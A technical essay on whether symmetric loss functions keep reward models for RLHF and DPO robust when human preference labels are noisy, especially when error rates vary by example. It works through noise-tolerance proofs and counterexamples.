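# Do symmetric loss functions stay robust when errors in human preference labels depend on the example?

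## Preference labels, label noise and symmetric losses

Developers train chatbots partly on human choices. An annotator reads a prompt with two responses and records which response is better. The developer uses many such records to train a reward model, a neural network that scores any single response, and then adjusts the chatbot so that its responses score higher. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT-6 and Claude 5 among the systems that depend on it.

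Some of the recorded choices are wrong, and a reward model that learns from them passes the mistakes on to the chatbot. One proposed protection is a symmetric loss function. A loss function is the formula that turns a model's score and a label into a penalty, and it is symmetric if the penalties for the two possible labels of an example always add up to the same number. With such a loss, wrong labels do no harm on average if every label is equally likely to be wrong. Human errors are probably not spread that evenly, because people make mistakes more easily when choosing between two nearly equal responses than between a good one and a bad one.

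### Training a reward model

The usual starting point is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every response a to a prompt has a true reward r(a), and that an annotator chooses between a and b with probability

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If two responses have equal rewards, each gets half the choices. A reward gap of 1 gives the better response 73% of the choices, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. The formula depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to the reward of every response to a prompt would not change these percentages.

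Nobody observes the true reward. The developer looks instead for the reward model under which the recorded choices are most probable, and this amounts to minimising the average of

−log σ(r(a) − r(b)) = log(1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b))))

over all pairs in which the annotator preferred a. This is the logistic loss. A model that scores the preferred response 3 points above the other pays a penalty of about 0.05, and one that scores it 3 points below pays about 3.05.

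For InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI had a contractor rank four to nine responses to each prompt, which gave 6 to 36 preference pairs. The reward model was a language model with 6 billion parameters, whose final layer OpenAI had replaced so that it output a single number. Misjudging one response in a ranking of nine can flip the labels of up to eight pairs, whereas the standard theory of label errors assumes that each label flips independently.

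Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) describe this training step as binary classification in *Direct Preference Optimization*, and Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) build on the same view in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*. The label y is +1 if the annotator preferred the first response, a, and −1 if the annotator preferred the second, b. The classifier's score for the pair is r(a) − r(b), and its prediction is the sign of that score. The margin z = y · (r(a) − r(b)) is positive when the model agrees with the label and negative when it disagrees. The logistic loss is ℓ(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)), and any other function of the margin can replace it. A peculiarity of preference data is that swapping the two responses reverses the signs of both the label and the score, so the margin does not change.

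Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which replaces the separate reward model r with a reward computed from the chatbot's own policy π. The reward of a response a is β log(π(a) / π_ref(a)), where π(a) is the probability of producing that response, π_ref(a) is that probability before this stage of training, and β is a constant. The loss is still a function of the difference between two rewards, so results about wrong preference labels are also relevant to DPO.

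### Uniform, class-conditional and instance-dependent noise

Let x be a preference pair, meaning the prompt and both responses. Its clean label is the label it would have without annotation error. Its flip rate ε(x) is the probability that the recorded label is the opposite of the clean one.

Noise is uniform when the flip rate is the same for every pair and for both labels. For example, an annotator who misclicks 5% of the time, regardless of what is on the screen, produces uniform noise with ε = 0.05. Many papers call this symmetric label noise, but the term is unrelated to the symmetry of a loss.

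Under class-conditional noise, the flip rate depends only on the clean label. Suppose an annotator reads carefully four times out of five and otherwise clicks on the first response shown. This annotator never errs when the first response is better, and errs 20% of the time when the second is. Nishimori and colleagues give a more extreme example, an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's output to GPT-3.5's, with error rates of 0 and 1. However, their noise model requires rates below 0.5, and the example is class-conditional only if GPT-4's response always comes first. If the order is random, the flip rate depends on which model wrote which response, which is a property of the pair.

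This last kind of noise is instance-dependent, meaning that ε(x) varies with the content of the pair. Near-ties are the standard example. Long technical answers are another, since an annotator may miss an error several paragraphs in. Pan and colleagues contrast two cases. In the first, the user asks to move an appointment to 10 AM and one response writes 2 PM, so nearly all annotators will make the same choice. In the second, one response offers practical help and the other offers sympathy. Annotators who value reassurance may pick the sympathetic response even if the practical one is better by the developer's standard.

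Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, call it "ungrounded" to assume that annotation errors do not depend on what the annotator is reading. In their model, the chance that a pair's label is flipped depends on the length of its responses, their perplexity (how improbable the text is under a language model) and the gap between their estimated rewards. These modelling choices are plausible, but testing them requires data on how real annotators err. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers agreed with one another on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and about 80% of the easiest, which suggests that errors do depend on the example.

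Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) give the mathematical definition in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*. They use "instance-dependent" only for flip rates that vary with x but are the same for both clean labels, and they treat separately the wider case in which the rate also depends on the label. In the wider case, they require each example's two flip rates to sum to less than 1. If the rates summed to exactly 1, the recorded label would carry no information about the clean one.

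### Two meanings of "clean label"

All these definitions measure errors against a clean label, and the literature uses that term in two ways.

The clean label can be read as a random draw from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, in which case an attentive annotator who picks the slightly worse of two responses has not made an error. Xu and colleagues model labels this way. They first draw a label according to the annotator's real preferences, then flip it with probability ε. If p is the Bradley-Terry probability of a label, the probability of recording that label is (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p). Menon and colleagues also allow clean labels to be uncertain, in classification generally, and define noise as additional uncertainty from outside.

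On the other reading, the clean label is fixed and marks the response with the higher true reward. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines error probability relative to a true preference of this kind, although its labels rate single responses rather than pairs. *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry, 2014) had earlier suggested using the best possible classifier's prediction as the clean label, which is the more probable label for each example. All randomness in the labels then counts as noise, and the noise rate generally varies between examples.

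Under the Bradley-Terry model, a careful annotator comparing two responses whose true rewards differ by 0.4 picks the worse one 40% of the time. The flip rate is zero if the clean label is defined as that annotator's choice, but 0.40 if it is defined as the better response. With a reward gap of 3, the second definition gives a flip rate of about 0.05. Under that definition, the Bradley-Terry model implies instance-dependent noise even when annotators are never careless.

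Now let a slipping mouse reverse 10% of all choices. Counted against random draws, the noise is uniform at 0.10. Counted against the better response, the flip rate is 0.42 for the close pair and 0.14 for the other. The same dataset is an example of uniform noise or of instance-dependent noise, depending on a definition. The one-half mark is less sensitive. If extra flips hit both labels of a pair at a rate e, the total flip rate against the better response falls short of one half by

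(1 − 2e) · (½ − σ(−|r(a) − r(b)|)),

which is positive for unequal rewards exactly when e is below one half. The two readings therefore agree about which pairs have mostly misleading labels, as long as the extra flips do not favour one label.

Both the fixed-label and random-draw readings have some support. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) aims for a reward model that orders responses as the true reward does, which fits the fixed label better. But a fixed label presupposes that one response is better, and *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) notes that such queries lack "unambiguous ground truth, especially for pairs of similar outputs". A random draw may describe near-ties more accurately.

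### Symmetric losses

A loss ℓ is symmetric if ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) has the same value for every margin z. The term "symmetric loss" also has other definitions in the literature. The table compares three symmetric losses with the two most familiar non-symmetric ones. The formulas come from *A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning* (Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama, 2021).

| Loss | ℓ(z) | Convex | ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) at z = 0 | at z = 1 | at z = 3 |
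|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 1 / (1 + e^z) | no | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ramp | max(0, min(1, (1 − z)/2)) | no | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unhinged | 1 − z | yes | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Logistic | log(1 + e^(−z)) | yes | 1.39 | 1.63 | 3.10 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − z) | yes | 2 | 2 | 4 |

A loss is symmetric if its values at margins z and −z add up to the same constant for every z. At z = 0, 1 and 3, the sums for the sigmoid loss are 0.50 + 0.50, 0.27 + 0.73 and 0.05 + 0.95, which all equal 1. For the logistic loss they are 0.69 + 0.69, 0.31 + 1.31 and 0.05 + 3.05, and for larger z they grow about as fast as z. The hinge loss meets this condition only for margins between −1 and 1.

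The sum is the total loss on a pair that appears twice in the data with opposite labels. Under the logistic loss, this total is lowest when the model scores the two responses equally, so contradictory labels pull the rewards together even when other pairs gave good grounds to keep them apart. Under a symmetric loss, the total is the same whatever scores the model gives, so the contradictory labels don't affect the rewards. Uniform noise amounts to adding such contradictory pairs at the same rate across all examples.

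A symmetric loss that never goes below zero cannot be convex (bowl-shaped, with no false minima for training to get stuck in), unless it is constant and therefore useless. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) avoids this problem by removing the hinge loss's floor at zero, so that the loss keeps falling as the model becomes more confident in a correct answer. The paper proves that the resulting unhinged loss is the only convex symmetric loss, up to scaling and shifting. In practice, the model's scores then have to be bounded, or the model can lower its loss forever by inflating them.

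Symmetric losses also limit what the model can learn. With unlimited data, the best score under the logistic loss is the log odds of the label, which in the Bradley-Terry model equals the reward gap between the two responses. Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019), in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, showed that symmetric losses cannot recover such probabilities. The best score under a symmetric loss shows only which label is more probable, so a reward model trained with one can at most rank the responses correctly. Nishimori and colleagues argue that a correct ranking is enough to improve a chatbot. They prove that if a reward orders all responses as the true reward does, optimising a policy against it raises the expected true reward above its starting level, provided the starting policy gives every response some probability and the responses are not all equally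 good.

### Noise tolerance and the open question

Risk is the expected loss over the distribution of pairs and labels. The clean risk uses clean labels, and the noisy risk uses the recorded ones. *Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization* (Manwani and Sastry, 2011) defines a loss as noise-tolerant if the scoring function that minimises the noisy risk agrees with the clean labels as often as the one that minimises the clean risk. The two functions need not be identical. For example, halving all the gaps between a reward model's scores does not change its choices.

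Van Rooyen and colleagues point out that a loss that is zero everywhere is tolerant in this sense but teaches the model nothing. They also define robustness for a loss together with a set of scoring functions, because the same loss can be robust with one set but not with another. The definition compares exact minimisers, so it describes training with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. It does not cover a large network that memorises individual wrong labels in a finite dataset.

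Symmetric losses are robust to uniform label noise with a flip rate below one half, because the noisy risk is a rescaled and shifted copy of the clean risk. Nishimori and colleagues extend this result to class-conditional noise in preference pairs. They concede that their analysis assumes flip rates do not depend on the pair, an assumption that real preference data often violate.

Without that assumption, how much of the guarantee remains depends on whether the flip rate varies between pairs and whether it stays below one half for every pair. A varying rate makes some pairs count for more in training than others. At one half, the recorded label carries no information about which response is better. The rate might exceed one half when, for example, most annotators miss a mistake in a fluent technical answer. Most labels then favour the wrong response, and collecting more of them only makes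 the wrong answer look more certain.

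## Why symmetric losses tolerate uniform noise

The proof for uniform noise takes a few lines of algebra. It applies the symmetry of the loss to each pair separately and uses the uniformity of the noise only at the end, when averaging over pairs.

### Noisy risk as a rescaled clean risk

Take one reward model and one preference pair. Let z be the model's margin on the clean label and ε the flip rate. With probability 1 − ε the recorded label agrees with the clean one, and the loss is ℓ(z). With probability ε it is the opposite label, so the margin changes sign and the loss is ℓ(−z). The expected loss on this pair is

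(1 − ε) ℓ(z) + ε ℓ(−z).

For a symmetric loss, ℓ(−z) = K − ℓ(z), where K is the constant to which the two penalties add up. Substituting this gives

(1 − ε) ℓ(z) + ε (K − ℓ(z)) = (1 − 2ε) ℓ(z) + Kε.

Now average over all pairs. Under uniform noise ε is the same number for every pair, so it comes out of the average. The result is the identity that Ghosh and colleagues proved:

noisy risk = (1 − 2ε) × clean risk + Kε.

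For the sigmoid loss, K = 1. If 20% of labels flip, a reward model with a clean risk of 0.10 has a noisy risk of 0.26, and one with a clean risk of 0.30 has a noisy risk of 0.38. The better model still has the lower risk at every flip rate below one half, because 1 − 2ε is then positive. At exactly one half, all models have the same noisy risk, and above one half, the order reverses.

The algebra works whether clean labels are random draws or mark the better response, but misclicks produce uniform noise only if clean labels are random draws. If clean labels mark the better response, the error rate ε varies between pairs and can't be factored out of the average.

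The identity holds for each scoring function separately, so in any set of functions, the one with the lowest clean risk also has the lowest noisy risk. The set can contain linear functions or large neural networks, and it need not contain a function that fits the data well. This matters for reward models, which are always restricted in at least one way. They score a pair by the difference between two rewards, so no reward model can rank a above b, b above c and c above a.

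The factor 1 − 2ε also makes reward models harder to tell apart. At ε = 0.4 it shrinks every difference in risk to a fifth, while the random error from having a finite sample stays about as large as before. Sampling error falls with the square root of the sample size, so telling two models apart takes roughly 25 times as many pairs. If the developer regularises by adding a penalty on large weights to the loss, the same noise weakens the data term fivefold but leaves the penalty unchanged, so training behaves as it would on clean labels with a penalty five times as strong. In a finite dataset, as Ghosh and colleagues note, the identity holds on average over all possible sets of flips, and the worse model can still have the lower loss under a particular set.

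### What the logistic and hinge losses lack

For a loss without the symmetry, the same steps give

noisy risk = (1 − 2ε) × clean risk + ε × average of [ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z)].

The last term now depends on the model. Under the logistic loss, the sum in brackets grows with the reward gap, so noise adds a penalty on large gaps, correct or not. The hinge loss has no such penalty when all margins lie between −1 and 1. Charoenphakdee and colleagues used this observation to build the barrier hinge loss, a convex loss that is symmetric inside a chosen interval and steeply penalises any score outside it.

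Manwani and Sastry showed with three data points that the extra term can change a model's decisions. The points lie on a line at 5, 10 and 11, and their clean labels are negative, negative and positive. The model has to choose a threshold above which it predicts "positive". On clean labels, the logistic loss puts the threshold at 10.51, and all three predictions are right. With 30% uniform noise, the threshold drops to 9.86, so the model misclassifies the point at 10 and its accuracy falls to two thirds. Noise also lowers the threshold from 10.50 to 8.31 with the exponential loss, and from 10.43 to 8.00 with the hinge loss, even though the model in the hinge example could also choose its slope.

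With the logistic loss, the model's predicted probabilities of a positive label must, at the optimum, add up to the expected number of positive labels, which is 1 with clean labels and 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.7 = 1.3 with noisy ones. The point at 5 is so far below the threshold that it contributes less than 0.01, so the predictions for the other two points must add up to about 1.3, and the prediction for the point at 10 rises to 0.53. The sigmoid loss puts its threshold at about 10.5 on clean labels, and by the identity the threshold stays there at any uniform noise rate below one half.

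Three data points are enough to disprove a general guarantee, but not to show how much harm noise usually does. Manwani and Sastry also trained classifiers on measurements of iris flowers. With 30% uniform noise, accuracy on clean labels fell from 98.7% to 83.7% for the hinge loss and to 90.1% for the logistic loss. Directly minimising the number of misclassified examples, which amounts to using a symmetric loss with K = 1, gave 97.5% without noise and 97.1% with it. In theory, the harm can be worse. Van Rooyen and colleagues cite a theorem of Long and Servedio showing that, for a family of convex losses that includes the logistic loss, uniform noise can reduce the best linear classifier to random guessing on data that a linear classifier could separate perfectly.

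A loss can tolerate uniform noise without being symmetric. Manwani and Sastry proved this for linear classifiers trained with the squared loss (1 − z)². The noise multiplies the best classifier's scores by 1 − 2ε, which does not change their signs. Symmetry is necessary for a stronger property. Van Rooyen and colleagues proved that only symmetric losses preserve the whole ordering of scoring functions by risk, including functions that pick their scores at random, for every distribution and every uniform noise rate below one half.

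They also proved that the logistic and hinge losses are robust to uniform noise when the model class is unrestricted. If the clean label favours the first response with probability p, the recorded label favours it with probability (1 − 2ε)p + ε, which is on the same side of one half as p. At ε = 0.2, a probability of 0.90 becomes 0.74, and the best logistic score falls from 2.20 to 1.05 but stays positive.

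Symmetric losses can still matter for large neural networks, because this result requires a free score for every pair, and a reward model has only one free number per response. Suppose a prompt has four responses with true rewards 0, 2, 4 and 5, and annotators almost always see one of three pairs: 5 against 0, 4 against 2, or 2 against 0. Clean labels are random draws, and 20% of them flip. Without the flips, the logistic loss would recover the gaps of 5, 2 and 2. The flips shrink the best-fitting gaps to 1.36, 0.99 and 0.99, because noise compresses large gaps more than small ones. The response worth 4 then scores 1.97 above the bottom one, and the response worth 5 scores only 1.36 above it. The logistic loss has reversed the top two, even though the noise is uniform and the model could give each response any reward. The sigmoid loss keeps them in order, as long as annotators compare them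 directly at least occasionally.

### From the lowest risk to a better chatbot

By the identity, training on noisy labels leads to the same optimum as training on clean ones. The identity does not show that this optimum is useful to a chatbot. Nishimori and colleagues make that connection through a property called classification calibration. A loss is classification-calibrated if minimising the expected loss on a single example always gives a score whose sign matches the more probable label. Charoenphakdee and colleagues found that a symmetric loss has this property if and only if it reaches lower values at positive margins than at zero and negative ones. The sigmoid, ramp and unhinged losses all meet this condition.

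The argument then needs two assumptions about the data. First, the response with the higher true reward must win more than half of the clean comparisons, as it does under the Bradley-Terry model, where clean labels are random draws. Second, every pair of responses must have some chance of appearing. Under these assumptions, a reward model that minimizes the expected loss on every pair has reward gaps that all have the right sign, so it is rank-preserving, meaning that it orders all responses as the true reward does.

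A rank-preserving reward improves the policy because of the form of the RLHF solution. RLHF maximises the learned reward minus β times a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The best policy under this objective is

π(a) = π_ref(a) · exp(r(a)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The factor exp(r(a)/β)/Z is larger for better responses, so probability moves from the lower end of the true ranking to the upper end, and the expected true reward rises. In DPO the ratio π(a)/π_ref(a) has the same role. Nishimori and colleagues show that the gain in expected true reward equals the covariance of that ratio with the true reward, which is positive when the two rise together.

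The step from calibration to ranking has a gap, because the proof takes a theorem about scoring functions that can treat every pair separately and applies it to differences between rewards. The gap is harmless for the sigmoid and ramp losses. Multiplying the true reward by a large enough number brings every pair arbitrarily close to its lowest expected loss, so some reward model does nearly as well as an unrestricted function. For the logistic loss, the four responses above are a counterexample. The noisy labels still favour the better response in every pair, but the minimiser misranks two of the responses.

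Even on clean labels, the unhinged loss produces a reward that is not rank-preserving. The loss needs a cap on rewards, and it pushes each response's reward to the top or bottom of the allowed range. Suppose three responses have true rewards 0, 1 and 3 and are compared equally often. The middle one beats the worst in 73% of comparisons and loses to the best in 88%. Because it loses more often than it wins, the unhinged loss gives it the lowest allowed reward, the same as the worst response. Uniform noise does not change this outcome, because the loss is perfectly tolerant of such noise.

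Minimizing the sigmoid or ramp loss recovers the ranking of the responses but not the size of the reward gaps. The best score depends only on which label is more probable, so a response that wins 51% of comparisons can end up as far ahead as one that wins 99%. The ramp loss, for example, reaches its minimum whenever every gap is in the right direction and at least 1. For the three responses just described, learned rewards of 0, 1 and 2 give the same loss as 0, 1 and 50.

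The policy will differ, though. Suppose it starts with equal probabilities, so the expected true reward is 1.33, and let β = 1. Learned rewards of 0, 1 and 2 raise the expected true reward to 2.24. Learned rewards of 0, 1 and 50 raise it to 3.00 by putting nearly all the probability on a single response. Both count as policy improvement, but in the second case β no longer controls how far the policy moves, and the outcome depends on incidental factors such as how long training ran. The logistic loss recovers the true gaps from clean labels, but not when 20% of labels flip, as the example of the four responses showed.

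### Swapping the two responses

Under class-conditional noise, the flip rate is ε₁ when the first response is better and ε₂ when the second is. The identity then fails in ordinary classification because the losses on the two classes shrink by different factors, 1 − 2ε₁ and 1 − 2ε₂. Ghosh and colleagues fix this by multiplying the loss on every recorded negative label by (1 − ε₁ + ε₂)/(1 − ε₂ + ε₁). This works if ε₁ + ε₂ is below 1, but it requires knowing or estimating both rates.

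Nishimori and colleagues argue that preference data need no such correction. Since swapping the two responses in a record leaves the margin unchanged, one can imagine swapping each pair with probability one half. According to their Lemma 1, the risk under class-conditional noise equals the risk under uniform noise with rate

π₁ε₁ + (1 − π₁)ε₂,

where π₁ is the share of pairs in which the first response is better. In their illustration π₁ = 0.8, ε₁ = 0 and ε₂ = 0.5, which gives a uniform rate of 0.1. Their Proposition 1 then follows from the identity: for a symmetric loss and any two reward models, the one with the lower clean risk also has the lower noisy risk.

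The appendix proves that swapping any set of pairs leaves the risk unchanged. It also proves that, after random swapping, the share of flipped labels is the same among pairs whose first response is better as among pairs whose second response is better. Both results are correct, but the second concerns averages over many pairs, whereas uniform noise requires every pair to have the same flip rate. Swapping a record after the annotator has labelled it cannot change how likely the annotator was to get that pair wrong, so a pair with a flip rate of 0.4 keeps that rate in its new order.

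A small example shows that the difference matters. The clean label here is fixed and marks the better response. Response A is better than B and always appears first. Response C is better than D and always appears second. The two pairs are equally frequent, and the annotator errs 40% of the time when the first response is better and never when the second is. This is class-conditional noise, with both rates below one half as the lemma requires. Compare two reward models under the sigmoid loss:

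| | Loss on A–B | Loss on C–D | Clean risk | Noisy risk, less a shared constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reward model | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Second reward model | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.21 |

The noise multiplies the loss on A–B by 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2 and leaves the loss on C–D unchanged. Leaving out a constant 0.2 that both risks share, the first model's noisy risk is (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.6)/2 = 0.32 and the second's is (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.3)/2 = 0.21. The first model has the lower risk on clean labels but the higher risk on noisy ones, so Proposition 1 is false as stated. Lemma 1 gives a uniform rate of 0.2, which would make the two figures 0.24 and 0.27.

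Swapping half of the records after annotation produces the equal averages derived in the appendix, with 20% of labels wrong in either position, but the noisy risks are still 0.32 and 0.21. The paper's illustration could not have revealed the problem because it plots the risk before and after swapping. It shows no change, and that part of the argument is correct.

A sigmoid loss above 0.5 means a wrong ranking, so each of the two reward models ranks one pair correctly and the other wrongly. A model that ranked both pairs correctly would also have the lowest noisy risk, so the reversal matters when no model in the class can do that.

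### What random positions can and cannot repair

The missing condition is that the responses must appear in random order. Suppose the developer tosses a coin for every pair to decide which response the annotator sees first, so A and C each appear first half of the time. The flip rate is 0.4 for one order and 0 for the other, so it averages 0.2 for both A–B and C–D. The noise is now uniform across pairs, and the better model again has the lower noisy risk, 0.24 compared with 0.27.

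If the clean labels are fixed, the argument only needs the better response to have the same chance of appearing first in every pair. If the clean labels are random draws, either response may be the preferred one, and the two possible labels of a pair have equal flip rates only if each response is equally likely to appear first. Ordering the responses by a fair coin flip meets both conditions. Nishimori and colleagues never state such a condition. The abstract of the journal version, *On Symmetric Losses for Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), still describes asymmetric preference noise as something that "can be effectively treated as symmetric noise".

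If annotators have already labelled the data in a fixed order, the correction by Ghosh and colleagues can still be applied, provided the rates are known. In the example, it multiplies the loss on every label favouring the second response by 0.6/1.4, or about 0.43. The noisy risks become 0.26 and 0.28, which are correctly ranked.

Randomizing the order of the two responses solves the problem of position bias only if the bias is equally strong for every pair. If an annotator defaults to the first response mainly when the two are hard to tell apart, the flip rate will still be higher on near-ties.

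They also don't help with the example Nishimori and colleagues use to motivate their noise model, an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's output to GPT-3.5's. In a milder version that stays within their limit of one half, the annotator judges carefully six times out of ten and otherwise picks GPT-4's response. The flip rate is then 0.4 when GPT-3.5 wrote the better response and 0 when GPT-4 did. This noise is class-conditional only if GPT-4's response always comes first, which rules out the random positions that Lemma 1 requires.

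Suppose GPT-3.5 wrote A and D, and GPT-4 wrote B and C. As in the table, the flip rates are 0.4 for A–B and 0 for C–D in either order, and the noisy risks are 0.32 and 0.21 even with perfectly random positions.

In the original version, the annotator picks GPT-4 every time, so every label is wrong on pairs where GPT-3.5 wrote the better response (a flip rate of 1) and correct on the rest (a flip rate of 0). Suppose GPT-3.5 wrote the better response in 10% of pairs and the order is random. Then 10% of labels are wrong whether the better response comes first or second, which are the same average error rates that mild uniform noise would produce.

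## What survives when the flip rate varies but stays below one half

The proof for uniform noise relies on the flip rate being the same for every pair only when it moves the factor 1 − 2ε outside the average. If the rate varies between pairs, the factor has to stay inside.

### Every pair keeps a positive weight

Take a pair x with flip rate ε(x), and let z be the model's margin on the clean label. Under a symmetric loss, the expected loss on this pair is still (1 − 2ε(x)) ℓ(z) + Kε(x). Averaging over pairs gives

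noisy risk = average of [(1 − 2ε(x)) × ℓ(z)] + K × average of ε(x).

Ghosh and colleagues derive this identity as a step toward their results for non-uniform noise. The last term is the same for every reward model, so training on noisy labels amounts to training on clean labels with a weight of 1 − 2ε(x) on each pair. The weight is 1 for a pair that annotators never get wrong, 0.5 at a flip rate of 25%, 0.2 at 40%, and 0.02 at 49%.

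If every flip rate is below one half, every pair's weight is positive, so the model still lowers its loss on each pair by agreeing with the clean label. The noise only changes how much each pair counts relative to the others when the model cannot fit all the clean labels. With the logistic loss, the extra penalty that noise puts on large reward gaps is heaviest on the noisiest pairs.

The identity assumes a single flip rate for each pair. This holds automatically if the clean label is fixed, because only one label can flip. If the clean label is random, both possible labels must flip at the same rate. Suppose attentive annotators prefer response a 60% of the time, and 40% of those choices flip while choices of b never do. Only 36% of the recorded labels then favour a, so the majority favours b even though both flip rates are below one half. Measured against a, the better response, this pair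 has a flip rate of 0.64.

### When some reward model makes no mistakes

Unequal weights are harmless if some reward model in the class has a clean risk of zero. A loss that is never negative and averages zero must be zero on every pair, so its average stays zero however the pairs are weighted. This is Ghosh and colleagues' first result for non-uniform noise. It effectively requires each pair's clean label to be fixed, because no model can agree with every outcome if the label is drawn at random.

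If the lowest clean risk in the class is some R above zero, they prove a weaker guarantee. No weight exceeds 1, so the best model has a weighted risk of at most R. The model that training selects from noisy labels has a weighted risk no higher than that. Its weights are all at least 1 − 2ε_max, where ε_max is the highest flip rate of any pair, so

clean risk of the learned model ≤ R / (1 − 2ε_max).

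With a maximum flip rate of 40%, the learned model's clean risk can be up to five times the lowest clean risk, R. The bound is 0.10 when R is 0.02, but it rises to 1 when R is 0.20, and every model satisfies a bound of 1 under the sigmoid loss.

The bound becomes tighter if we use the largest weight that occurs instead of 1, which changes the factor to (1 − 2ε_min) / (1 − 2ε_max). For flip rates between 30% and 40%, this factor is 2 rather than 5. For uniform noise it is 1, which recovers the exact guarantee. With unlimited data, the possible damage therefore depends on how unequal the weights are, not on how many labels are wrong.

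The sigmoid loss never reaches zero, even for a model that ranks every pair correctly, so the zero-risk result does not apply to it. Ghosh and colleagues therefore give the loss an adjustable slope, ℓ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(cz)). As c grows, the loss approaches a count of errors. They prove that if some model ranks every pair correctly, then for any large enough c, the minimiser of the noisy risk does too. They prove the same for the ramp loss and for a similar loss built from the normal distribution.

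An example with a length bias shows why the slope matters. Suppose the more accurate response is always better, so accuracy determines the clean label. Accuracy gaps are spread evenly from 0 to 10 points. The two responses differ in length by one unit, and the better response is longer half the time. Annotators err 40% of the time when the better response is shorter and never when it is longer. The reward model scores each response as accuracy + λ × length, where λ is learned in training.

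Setting λ to zero ranks every pair correctly, and it also minimises the clean risk. But a positive λ increases the margins on pairs with weight 1 and reduces them on pairs with weight 0.2, and the sigmoid loss rewards larger margins even on pairs that the model already ranks correctly. The noisy risk is lowest at

λ = (ln 5) / c ≈ 1.61 / c.

With c = 1, one unit of length adds as much to the learned reward as 1.61 points of accuracy, and the reward misranks about 8% of pairs. With c = 10, it misranks about 0.8%.

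No finite slope brings the error to zero here, so the theorem needs one more condition. The proof gives a sufficient slope for each competing model separately, but the theorem requires a single slope that works against all of them. Values of λ just above zero cause mistakes only on extremely close pairs, and the closer λ is to zero, the steeper the loss must be to rule it out. A lower limit on the accuracy gaps solves the problem. For example, if no gap is smaller than 0.5, any slope above about 2.2 gives a perfect ranking. A finite set of pairs without exact ties always has such a limit, though with many near-ties the slope may have to be very steep.

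A reward model that is free to scale up its rewards can produce the same effect as a steeper slope c, since only the product cz enters the loss. Weight penalties and early stopping limit this scaling. In DPO, the constant β acts as the slope. Nishimori and colleagues set it to 0.1 in their language-model experiments, so a margin of 3 requires training to multiply the odds of one response against the other by e^30. Over a response of 300 tokens, this is a modest increase of about 10% per token.

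### When the model can score every pair freely

Menon and colleagues do not require that some model makes no mistakes. They instead assume an unrestricted model class, in which each pair can be scored independently of the others. Minimising a weighted average of the losses then means minimising the loss on each pair separately, and multiplying a pair's loss by a positive weight does not change which score minimises it. Under a symmetric loss, the same scoring functions are therefore optimal for noisy and clean labels. This holds even if the clean labels are random, provided that both possible labels of a pair flip at the same rate, below one half.

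The same argument covers models that are only close to optimal. Call a model's risk minus the lowest possible risk its excess risk. Each pair contributes a non-negative amount to the excess, and converting noisy excess into clean excess multiplies each contribution by 1 / (1 − 2ε(x)). Hence

clean excess risk ≤ noisy excess risk / (1 − 2ε_max).

At a maximum flip rate of 40%, a noisy excess of 0.01 guarantees a clean excess of at most 0.05. This result has the same factor of five as Ghosh and colleagues' bound but is stronger in that the clean excess shrinks as more data reduces the noisy excess. Their bound stays at five times the lowest clean risk however much data the developer collects. However, it applies to every model class, including the restricted ones for which the optimal functions can differ.

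A bound that depends on the maximum flip rate becomes uninformative if even one pair is very noisy. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2018), in *Learning from binary labels with instance-dependent noise*, the journal version of the same work, give a second bound that includes an average over the flip rates. They conclude from it that a few very noisy examples do little harm. That is true, but the bound does not support it, because it is a weighted geometric mean of the first bound and a number at least as large as the highest possible loss. It therefore never improves on the first bound when the first bound is informative.

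Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, supply what is missing. They call the weight 1 − 2ε(x) the relative signal strength of an example, meaning how far the noisy label probability is from one half compared with the clean one. For the error rate, they prove that for any threshold κ above zero,

clean excess error ≤ share of pairs with weight κ or less + noisy excess error / κ.

Suppose 2% of pairs have a flip rate of 49%, the rest have at most 20%, and the noisy excess error is 0.01. The bound that uses the maximum rate gives 0.50. Setting the threshold just below 0.6 gives about 0.037, because the formula then counts the worst 2% of pairs as errors and uses the 20% limit for the rest.

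Zhu and colleagues also prove that, with two classes, no method trained only on noisy labels can guarantee an excess error below half the share of low-weight examples plus a term that shrinks as one over the square root of the sample size. In the worst case, a learner can therefore do little better than to ignore the noise and minimise disagreements with the recorded labels. The team tested this approach on CIFAR-N, a set of images with real human labelling errors. A linear classifier on features from a self-supervised network, trained as if the labels were correct, achieved the best result at the time.

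### How much of this is due to symmetry?

A model that can score every pair freely loses very little when the flip rate varies in this way. If both labels of a pair flip at the same rate, below one half, the majority of recorded labels for that pair is still correct, as it is under uniform noise. Such a model can recover these majorities by minimising any classification-calibrated loss. Menon and colleagues remark that the loss a developer minimises on noisy labels need not be symmetric, and the journal version of their paper names the hinge, logistic and exponential losses as alternatives.

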